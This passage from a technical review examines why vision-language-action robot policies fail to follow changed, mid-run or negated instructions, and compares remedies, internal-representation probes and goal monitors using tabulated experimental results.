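A more direct test is to delete the instruction given to a normally trained model. Fang and colleagues found that, without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. But a robot that does the usual task when it has no instruction might still do a different task when told to.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a counterfactual test that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but changes the instructions. Its 50 tasks require a different object, something that was only background in the demonstrations, a longer sequence of actions, or an object missing from the fine-tuning data. They ran each policy 50 times on each task.

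| Policy | LIBERO success with no instruction | New instruction: did the requested task | New instruction: did the original training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0's results show that the two tests measure different things. It did badly without an instruction, which makes it look dependent on language, yet when it received a new instruction it did the old task almost five times as often as the requested one. An empty prompt may simply be unlike anything in its training, whereas a new instruction looks ordinary enough for the policy to carry on as usual.

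Lack of skill explains some of these failures, since the robot had never picked up many of the requested objects during fine-tuning. But when Fang and colleagues removed the training-task object from the scenes in one suite and kept the same instructions, average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In many cases, the robot could do the new task but went for the old target when it was present.

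Jiang and colleagues ran a test that separates skill from goal more cleanly. In the LIBERO Object scenes, they changed only the object named in the instruction. Each newly named object was the usual target in another of the scenes, so the policies had practised picking it up, though in a different arrangement. The researchers recorded which object the arm clearly moved towards and which task it completed. Two of the four policies were VLAs, and the other two, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, were world-action models.

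| Setting | Policy | Went for new target | Completed new task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO Object | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Six real scenes | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
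| Six real scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

On real robots, π0.5 picked the old target in 74.2% of trials and the new one in 5.8%. These failures come from a wrong goal rather than drift or a lack of skill. The two world-action models also almost never went for the new target, even though they had learned to predict video.

The failure also depends on how the possible targets differ. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot experiments, each scene had one task with 20 demonstrations and, in most scenes, two others with one demonstration each. After training mostly on picking up a can of Coke, π0.5 went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials when asked for Sprite or Fanta. But after training mostly on picking up the middle one of three identical cups, it went for the middle cup in 15 of 20 trials when asked for the left or right one.

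Some of the errors concerned when to stop. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often added the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

### How an instruction can be represented without governing the action

Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction still had an effect inside these networks. They applied each model's output layers to its intermediate layers to see what movement it would have produced at that stage. Changing the instruction changed these predictions, and naming another object in the scene changed them more than naming one that wasn't there. But random sentences changed them most, so a large change doesn't mean that the arm was turning towards the requested object.

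Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to identify the object named in the instruction. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes were right almost every time, both before and after fine-tuning. This accuracy is less surprising given that the probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words. It shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the name, but not that the name reached the part of the network that chooses movements, or that the model had matched it to the right object in the image.

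A policy can register an instruction and still not follow it. Suppose it gives each object 3 points for being the usual target in the scene and 1 point for being named in the instruction, then goes for the object with the highest score. In training, the instruction always names the usual target, here the ketchup, so the ketchup gets 4 points and everything else gets 0. If a user asks for the milk instead, the ketchup gets 3 points and the milk gets 1. Anyone who saw these scores could tell that the user had named the milk, but the robot still fetches the ketchup. If the weights were swapped, the policy would have made the same choices throughout training but would now fetch the milk.

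Real networks are much more complicated, but Jiang and colleagues found signs of a shift in this balance. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activity at the instruction words grouped mainly by the object named. Afterwards, its activity in the intermediate layers grouped mainly by scene. When the researchers split the activity into 12 components, all 12 had moved towards encoding the scene and away from encoding the target, at every layer they analysed from the second onward.

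Their attention analysis is harder to interpret. Attention is how one part of the network draws on information from another, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action expert through attention. For π0.5, instruction words accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in LIBERO and 9.7% on real robots. In one example, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the new target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

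An instruction can have a large effect even when it receives a small share of attention. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the instruction received only about 1.7% of the attention, yet replacing it with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%. Jiang and colleagues say their findings don't establish what causes the failure.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, come closer to a cause because they intervened on the networks. They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. While a policy was choosing its first movements, they blocked the action-producing part from attending to one kind of input at a time. To see which way each input was pushing, they compared the internal state $h$ with its average on each of the two original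 pairings:

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average for the task in the instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the task that normally went with the camera angle. A positive $m$ means that the state is closer to the cue's task. In all the models whose layers were examined, the image pushed the state toward the cue's task in the early layers. Later layers could use the instruction to pull it back. This correction was most effective in SmolVLA, a small open VLA, and much weaker in models that took the shortcut.

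The behaviour differed just as much. With the angles swapped, π0 attempted the task associated with the cue in 99% of runs and SmolVLA in none, although both had trained on the same recordings. So the data alone doesn't determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. However, SmolVLA completed the requested task in only 10% of these runs.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), requires no new demonstrations. It computes one action chunk with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

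$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

If $\omega=1$, this is the normal action. Suppose the old target is at 0 cm, the new one is at 10 cm, and the policy aims for 0 cm without the instruction and 6 cm with it. Setting $\omega$ to 1.5, the value used for π0.5, moves the aim to 9 cm. But if the instruction moved the aim by only 1 cm, CAG moves it to 1.5 cm and the robot still takes the old object.

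The action without an instruction can come from the same model with its prompt removed, or from a second model trained only on images. With a second model, π0.5's success at the requested LIBERO-CF tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while the share of runs in which it completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The fall was almost three times the rise, so many runs that would have completed the old task now completed neither. OpenVLA-OFT, which depended most on the scene, rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with $\omega$ set to 3. Raising $\omega$ further makes the robot's movements less accurate.

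On real robots, CAG raised average success by 17.2 percentage points, but π0.5 still went for the middle cup in 12 of 20 trials when asked for the left or right one. Computing each action chunk also took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that strengthening the instruction's influence does not necessarily help the robot reach the target's current position, because the words may instead trigger a familiar movement.

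Extra demonstrations helped at least as much. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 the usual 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene, plus zero, one or two of each of four neglected tasks, and ran ten trials of each.

| Demonstrations of each neglected task | Successes without CAG | Successes with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

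A second demonstration therefore did slightly more for the policy that already had one than CAG did.

### Training objectives that reward use of the instruction

LangForce changes the training objective instead. Alongside the usual loss for predicting actions, it rewards the policy for making the following quantity large:

$$\log\pi(a\mid v,\ell)-\log p(a\mid v)\;=\;\log\frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

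The left side compares the full policy with one that sees only the image. The right side is large when the instruction is much easier to guess from the scene and the action together than from the scene alone. The network has 64 extra inputs that gather information for the action expert. During training, these inputs sometimes come before the instruction, where they can draw only on the image, and sometimes after it. The robot runs only the version where they come after the instruction, so LangForce doesn't slow it down.

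However, the average of this quantity under the true probabilities is $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, so the bound $H(\ell\mid v)$ also limits the reward. In a scene that only ever comes with one instruction, the average reward is zero. Any benefit from such data would have to come from the network's imperfect estimates of these probabilities or from the change in its design.

Lian and colleagues got their best result with more varied data. After training on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of trials in SimplerEnv, a simulator for testing policies trained on real-robot data, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. The extra inputs alone accounted for 2.3 points of the gain. In RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm trained to pick up four vegetables in one scene, it rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

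Xu and colleagues split the problem differently. Their system first learns, without instructions, which movements are possible in a scene, and then learns to use the instruction to choose among them. *APT* applies this idea to ordinary VLAs by pretraining the action expert. In the first stage, the action expert learns from images and actions alone while the vision-language model stays fixed. In the second, the researchers add new layers, include the instruction as an input, and train the whole policy together.

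The fix for this vision shortcut begins, perhaps surprisingly, with training a policy on vision alone, without instructions. The reasoning is that an action expert normally starts from random weights, picks up the shortcut early, and sends disruptive updates back into the vision-language model, which then loses some of its grasp of language. An action expert already trained to produce movements should do less damage. In a simulated pick-and-place test, adding the first stage raised the success rate of an otherwise similar policy from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also unfamiliar.

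The training scenes in that test contained several objects and a randomly chosen target. A policy that saw only the scene therefore had to learn several possible movements for it, and the instruction then determined which one to use. If each scene had only one task, the first stage might learn the shortcut.

*APT* also compares the two approaches on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. One set of tests swaps object positions but keeps the instruction, and the other changes the instruction to request a different object in the same scene. The table gives average success over the four suites, using the better of two versions of APT.

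| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when the objects moved. *APT* suggests that forcing a tight link between words and actions made the policy neglect the visual information it needed to adjust its movements. APT had the highest average in both columns but still failed in nearly three-quarters of trials.

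### Scrubbing the visual cue

Gerigk and colleagues tried to make it harder for the policy to infer the task from the scene. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the policy's image features, while those features are trained to make the classifier fail. Wen and colleagues' remedy for copying similarly trains two networks against each other. The table shows LIBERO results after the researchers swapped the two camera angles, averaged over three training runs.

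| Policy | Attempted the cue's task, before → after | Completed the requested task, before → after | Success with the original angles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of the three runs. In the third, the robot still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot whose training had paired each task with a cup colour and a background. When those cues were swapped, scrubbing raised success from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for a version with an older vision-language model. However, the researchers trained only one policy per condition.

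After scrubbing, new probes could still identify the task from the image features, but the visual cue no longer controlled the robot. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the instruction was easy to decode but didn't control the robot. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, so the instruction became the more dependable guide.

They also tried penalising the policy for attending to the image. By their measure, the instruction then influenced the internal state far more than the image did, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of runs and π0.5 in 79%. This is another reason to be cautious about explaining the failure by what a network attends to.

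The reported gains from scrubbing may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers set its strength partly by checking success with the cues swapped, which is also what they were trying to improve. They tested it only on pairs of tasks. In a home, the robot often needs to see the things that give a task away, such as dirty dishes beside a sink.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad training

Most of these failures occurred in models that researchers had fine-tuned on a small number of scenes. They are therefore good evidence of what narrow fine-tuning can do to a broadly trained model, but weaker evidence about the model before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues compared the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models, but tested only the fine-tuned ones on the robot tasks.

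Some evidence suggests that broad training helps. After fine-tuning π0.5 to pick up a cup, Fang and colleagues asked it for a Rubik's Cube and a toy basketball, two objects absent from the fine-tuning data. It succeeded in 50% and 60% of trials, respectively, though the shortcut still accounted for four of the five failures with the cube. Gerigk and colleagues found that pretraining on varied robot tasks gave the instruction more influence at the start of fine-tuning. In *APT*'s real pick-and-place tests, the instruction named one of several objects on the table, and π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 trials with familiar objects and 11 of 20 with unfamiliar ones.

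None of these experiments tested whether a broadly trained model, before any narrow fine-tuning, follows an instruction for an unusual task in a scene that strongly suggests another. The bound implies that this should depend more on how many tasks people recorded in each kind of scene than on how many scenes they visited. Recordings from a thousand kitchens leave $H(\ell\mid v)$ close to zero if everyone who stands at a sink is washing up. A large dataset can have the same problem if it combines many small ones, each with its own scenes and tasks.

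Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which they regard as the fundamental solution. Attaching new instructions to existing recordings would be cheaper, but *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) points out that the recordings may not contain a demonstrated action that matches the new instruction.

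## Instructions that call up a memorised task, and prohibitions that are ignored

A robot that takes the vision shortcut does the usual task whatever the user asks for. Other robots respond to a new instruction, but they switch to a different task from training, not the one the user wanted. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, call this instruction-action binding. The policy uses the instruction to retrieve a memorised family of movements, without working out what the present scene requires.

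They contrast two idealised policies:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid o,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(o,r(\ell))\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid o,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big)$$

In the grounded policy, $r(\ell)$ is the thing the instruction refers to, and $g$ finds it in the current image. In the lookup policy, $k(\ell)$ is the demonstrated instruction most similar to the new one, and the robot performs the movements demonstrated for it. If the milk was on the left in every demonstration and someone moves it to the right, the grounded policy reaches right, while the lookup policy still reaches left.

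The training data hardly distinguishes the two. Even in LIBERO's ordinary test scenes, objects are usually within 2 cm of their position in some demonstration. If the instruction alone nearly determines the movement, looking at the scene improves the prediction very little. This is the previous section's argument with scene and instruction swapped.

Chen and colleagues tested two fine-tuned VLAs on LIBERO-PRO. They separated changes that leave the correct action largely the same from changes that require a different one. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

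| Change | Does the right action change? | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | No | 96% | 92% |
| Different-looking objects | No | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swapped | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | Yes | 26% | 20% |

The last row depends on a correction to LIBERO-PRO's released code. The released code took the instruction from a file name, so the policy still received the original instruction while the simulator scored the new task. π0.5's 1% score on changed requests in *APT*'s comparison, given in the previous section, may come from the uncorrected code.

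### What the robot does instead

Success rates don't show what a robot did when it failed. Chen and colleagues therefore ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes, and a person labelled each trial by comparing it with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks. In 264 trials (69%), the robot followed a familiar behaviour: the original task in 200, another demonstrated task in 59 and a mixture in 5. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 101 trials. In only 16 (4%) did it move with no recognisable purpose. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

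The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose. In 90 of the runs, they only moved the target by 10 cm or reworded its location, so the familiar behaviour could still be right. Without those runs, the figure is 87%.

The 59 runs in which the robot did a different demonstrated task are the best evidence for binding, because a robot that ignored the instruction would have kept to the original task. Most of these runs came from LIBERO Goal, where the robot did another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs when the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once.

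Other tests showed that these robots were still using their cameras. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 usually followed it. In another nine runs, they kept the instruction the same, put a different object in the target's usual place, and shifted that object by 10 cm. All nine times, the robot followed the wrong object to its shifted position and picked it up, whereas a robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it.

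### Replacing what the action expert reads

The action expert receives the image and instruction through a set of numbers that the vision-language model computes from them. Chen and colleagues took 45 runs in which π0.5 had done a demonstrated task other than the one instructed, and compared these numbers with those produced by each of the ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot did. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

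They then tested for a causal effect. While the robot was doing one LIBERO Object task, they replaced the numbers at every step with those from the first image and instruction of another task. They tried all 50 suitable pairs of tasks, four times each. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 controls. The result was similar for GR00T N1.7, where this happened in 121 runs and no controls.

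No run completed the substituted task, which isn't surprising because the arm was acting on a frozen picture of a different scene. The replacement changed both the image and the instruction, so we can't tell which of them redirected the arm. An offline test on recordings from a real arm changed them separately. Changing only the instruction's contribution redirected the predicted movement in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, while changing only the image's contribution did so in about a fifth.

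### Equivariant Counterfactual Training

If the instruction alone is enough to predict the movement, the obvious remedy is to add demonstrations where it isn't enough. More of the original demonstrations didn't help π0.5. When it was trained on all of LIBERO's demonstrations rather than a quarter of them, its success with swapped objects stayed about the same in three suites and fell in the fourth. Chen and colleagues' method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), adds scenes where the same instruction calls for a different movement.

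1. Take a demonstration and mirror or shift the objects in the simulated scene.
2. Transform the path of the gripper in the same way.
3. Have a controller follow the new path in the new scene, record the resulting actions, and keep the recording only if the task succeeds.
4. Pair the new demonstration with the original, and train on both in the same update.

Writing $(o,\ell,a)$ for the original and $(o',\ell,a')$ for its partner, the loss is the ordinary imitation loss summed over the pair:

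$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\pi(o,\ell),a)+L(\pi(o',\ell),a')\big]$$

In tests with swapped objects, π0.5's average success rose from 36% to 59%. The extra demonstrations alone took it to 56%, so the pairing added little. In tests with a changed request, success rose only from 21% to 28%, and the pairing didn't contribute to that gain. But on CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose recordings already include the same instruction in different layouts, pairing existing demonstrations raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. That comparison used one training run with pairing and one without.

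The test on a real arm held the amount of data constant. A person hand-guided the arm through 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box, either all in one layout or spread over four mirrored layouts.

| Training | Familiar layout | Unseen positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37/40 | 35/40 |

The variety of layouts clearly accounts for most of the gain. The further five successes from pairing could be chance.

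In an early version of ECT, which mirrored the LIBERO Object scenes from front to back, success in the original scenes fell from 94% to 24%. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image after mirroring, but the arm had to reach somewhere else. The instruction therefore no longer determined the movement, and the image didn't clearly determine it either. A policy that picked one movement at random and kept to it might have succeeded about half the time, so this one may have been picking again with each action chunk.

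Ordinary success stayed at 93% with left-to-right mirroring and was 97% when a shift was added to the front-to-back mirror. With swapped objects, success in these small trial runs was only 1% and 2%, respectively. Making the two scenes look different kept the policy from getting worse, but didn't by itself teach it to find a moved object.

ECT also helps a policy only with distinctions that its training data contains. In the Spatial suite, when the researchers asked for a new destination, the ordinary policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs and the ECT policy in 3. When they named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so nothing in that suite's data required the policy to attend to the object's name.

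### Seeing the object and reaching for its old place

If the arm goes back to where the milk used to be, most tests that move an object can't show whether the word "milk" or the look of the scene prompted it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates the two by keeping a LIBERO Object scene but asking for a different object, one that was now away from its training position, and recording where the gripper first closed.

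| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's usual place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three policies mostly took the vision shortcut. The π family took what *Seeing Is Not Reaching* calls an instruction shortcut and went to the place associated with the name in training.

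This complicates Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually went for the old target when the instruction named another object. Targets in LIBERO Object appear at only two positions, so the old target may often have stood in the new object's usual place. Some of those failures could therefore be instruction shortcuts.

π0.5 did seem to locate the object. When the researchers moved an object, attention from its name in the instruction moved with it, and was on average 6.4 times as strong there as across the image as a whole. In the other policies they measured, it stayed close to the image average. π0.5 already had this ability before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO.

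To find out whether the arm used this information, the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the action expert, one at a time. The grounding route carries the object's name into the image features and from there to the action expert, while the direct route carries the instruction's words straight to the action expert. They tested each block in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another.

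| π0.5, 200 runs each | Reached the moved object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 | 15 |
| Grounding route cut | 0 | 5 |
| Direct route cut | 64 | 81 |

These counts of reaches exclude two tasks in which the moved object stood at another target's usual place. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches, so the words were directing the arm towards the old place while the image was guiding it to the new one. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same spot, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. With the direct route cut, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in those scenes.

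The remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), strengthens one route and removes the other while the robot runs. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the action expert makes to the action chunk in one step of flow matching, and let $\Delta_{\text{no ground}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{no direct}}$ be the changes it would make with each route blocked. PSG uses

$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta_{\text{no direct}}+5\,\big(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{no ground}}\big)$$

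The second term isolates the effect of finding the named object in the image and multiplies it by five. Counterfactual action guidance (CAG), described in the previous section, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, including both routes.

When object positions were swapped in LIBERO Object, PSG raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, while CAG left it almost unchanged at 16.4%. For the alphabet soup, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, as the arm went more often to the soup's old position. PSG lowered success on ordinary tasks only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. On LIBERO-CF, which changes the request instead of the object positions, PSG and CAG had similar success rates of 18.2% and 17.9%.

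PSG can only amplify information the policy already has. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little extra attention to the right bottle. When targets had moved more than 30 cm, the arm reached half of them but completed the task in only 13% of runs.

### Changing the instruction partway through

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested what happens when the user changes the request after the robot has started moving. Two LIBERO tasks share a scene and differ only in which of two identical bowls the robot should fetch. π0 and π0.5 followed a new instruction in 80 of 80 runs when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, well before the gripper closed on anything.

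Their explanation builds on a point from the previous section. Once the arm is on its way, the scene shows which task it is doing, so a policy can ignore the instruction from then on without raising its training loss. Adding any number of demonstrations with one fixed instruction each would not change this.

A further test supports the explanation. In LIBERO Goal, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20. But when only the object's destination changed, it followed all 48 switches made up to step 40. While the arm is still fetching the bowl, the policy needs the instruction because the arm's position doesn't show where the bowl should go.

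Li and colleagues get around the problem by moving the arm to a position from a successful run of the new task and letting the policy continue from there. For π0.5, this raised success after late switches from 1.2% to 93.1%. Returning the arm to its starting pose and restarting instead gave 90.0%.

### "Do not put the bowl on the stove"

Prohibitions are hard for a robot that looks up the nearest demonstrated instruction, because "do not put the bowl on the stove" closely resembles "put the bowl on the stove". Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave such prohibitions to a version of OpenVLA, an older open VLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO Goal. They checked the success conditions of all ten tasks at every step to tell which task the robot had done.

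OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%), about as often as it completed a task when asked to (78%). In the other 25 runs it completed nothing. This probably wasn't obedience, because it also completed nothing whenever it failed an ordinary instruction. With tasks and starting positions matched, it did the task in 76 of 92 runs when told not to and 81 of 92 when asked to, a difference that could easily be chance.

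This evidence comes from one model in one simulated scene. None of the ten fine-tuning instructions contained a negation, so the experiment can't show how a VLA trained on prohibitions would behave. Each prohibition tested ruled out a harmless task altogether, rather than a particular way of doing it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Tell Robot What Not to Do*, 2026) tested newer models on exclusions, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". π0.5 followed these instructions in 2.6% of simulated runs. With a hamburger, fries and chips on the table, a robot that picked at random would avoid the chips two times in three, so naming the chips seems to make the robot more likely to pick them. Some of the benchmark's instructions, though, combine several exclusions, which are harder to satisfy by luck.

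The proposed remedy, NegaAlign, needs no new robot demonstrations. It matches each exclusion with ordinary instructions that would satisfy it, such as one to place the hamburger, and trains small added layers so that the network treats the exclusion like one of those instructions. Success rose to 88.45% in simulation, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on real tasks. Because the method adapts a model to a given set of exclusions, the robot may just have memorised how to respond to them. Testing it on exclusions outside that set, but with familiar objects, would be a good way to check whether it had learned what "except" means.

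### Where OpenVLA represents its goal

Srivastava and Aqlan traced the goal through OpenVLA's 32 layers. They ran the model on the same image with two different instructions, copied part of its internal activity from the second run into the first, and measured how far the model's first predicted action moved towards the second task. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means a complete switch to the second task.

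| Activity copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction's words that differ | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| The last position of the prompt | 0.04 | – | 0.77 |

So the model first represents the goal in its activations at the instruction's words. Between layers 12 and 16, most of this information moves to the last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its first action value.

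As with the object names in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the network encoded the word "not", but that information didn't control the arm. A simple classifier could tell "not" from a neutral word of the same length perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28. But a second classifier, trained to identify the goal, gave the forbidden task a probability of at least 0.73, much as it did for the plain request. When the instruction named another task, that probability was at most 0.05.

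Whether editing the goal changed the robot's task depended on the layer and the kind of edit. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity at the instruction's words in layer 8 made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed patterns and one-off edits between layers 12 and 20 failed to do so in all 158 runs. OpenVLA produces its action values one after another, and the later ones can still draw on the unedited instruction. To redirect the robot from a late layer, the researchers had to edit the activity for every action value as it was produced, which worked in 15 of 18 runs at layer 24.

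### Monitoring for a competent mistake

Robots often run with a failure detector that checks for signs that the instructed task is going wrong. A robot that smoothly does a forbidden task shows few such signs. A detector based on how uncertain OpenVLA was about its next action flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs.

Srivastava and Aqlan built a monitor that compares the goal read from the network with the goals the instruction allows. If $A$ is the set of allowed outcomes and $p(k)$ the estimated probability that the robot is pursuing goal $k$, the score at each step is

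$$s=\max_{k\notin A}\log p(k)-\max_{k\in A}\log p(k)$$

which is positive when a forbidden goal looks likelier than any allowed one. The monitor raises an alarm if the score stays high for ten steps.

When the instruction was a prohibition, it flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but also all 25 in which the robot completed nothing. It was responding to the task named in the prohibition, so a rule that flagged any instruction containing the word "not" would have performed equally well.

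It was more useful when the instruction changed partway through a run. OpenVLA followed 35% of 285 such changes. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a run that ignored the change above one that followed it. Guessing would score 0.5. They compared runs only within the same pair of tasks, because some pairs were so much harder than others that the pair and the timing alone were enough to get a high overall score.

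| Monitor | Score within task pairs |
|---|---|
| Goal read from OpenVLA's last layer | 0.88 |
| Goal estimated from the camera image and instruction | 0.87 |
| Rate at which each pair ignored changes, and their timing | 0.76 |
| Predicted success | 0.74 |
| Uncertainty about the next action | 0.59 |

The second row matters in practice because a monitor that doesn't use the policy's internals did about as well as one that does. However, most of the runs where the policy ignored the change stalled. Only 23 completed a wrong task, so there is little evidence about policies that competently carry out the wrong task.

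### Robots that never stand still

Standing still would have satisfied every OpenVLA prohibition, but current policies may be unable to choose it. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies an empty instruction in LIBERO Goal and ran each from the same 200 starting states. A run counted as standing still if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its start, touched nothing and completed nothing.

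None of the six stood still even once.

| Policy | Completed some task with no instruction | Completed the requested task with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' fine-tune | 63.0% | 92.5% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 92.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 43.5% | 96.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 95.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 75.5% |

These figures show that, without an instruction, π0.5 nearly always completes a task in LIBERO Goal, most often putting the bowl on the plate. Its earlier score was only about 10% because the benchmark counts a completed task as a failure unless it is the one being scored.

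The two GR00T policies also always moved when given instructions that no robot could carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and they completed one of the scene's tasks in 61% and 73% of runs. A lookup policy would behave this way, because some demonstrated instruction is always nearest and the policy has no way to return "none of these". Behavioral cloning doesn't provide that option, since every recording comes with a task and a movement, and some datasets even delete the moments when the robot is still.

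Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This never kept a robot still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary requests from 75.5% to 1.0%.

A gate outside the policy worked better. It computes the first action chunk with and without the instruction, and holds the arm still if the two chunks are nearly the same. It reliably stopped five of the six policies when the instruction was empty or was just "do something" or "xxx". But with π0.5, it let through 34% of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22% of valid requests.

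The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T N1.7 with 15% of the instructions replaced by blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, for which the correct action was to hold still. In 1,800 runs with empty or meaningless instructions, the three resulting policies never completed a task, though with two of them the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. But when the instruction named something absent from the scene, such as a banana or a television, they still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as the version without this training. They had learned to recognise non-instructions but not to check whether a request was possible. All of these results come from one simulated kitchen.

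## How robots are taught from human video and where the intent comes from

Video of people doing everyday tasks records their actions but not their reasons. It may therefore be no better a guide to intent than recordings of a robot under remote control, even though the people in it are acting for their own reasons.

### What a video of a person leaves out

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, describes several gaps besides the missing robot commands. The images don't fully reveal the forces involved, such as how tightly someone grips an egg. A hand has a different shape and range of movement from a gripper, and a camera on someone's head films the task from a different position than a robot's cameras do.

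Human video also leaves out the purpose of the task. It can shape a policy in training or give the policy extra context when the robot runs. But the survey treats the task description, such as an instruction or a picture of the goal, as a separate input, so someone usually has to provide it.

### Movement, outcome and intention

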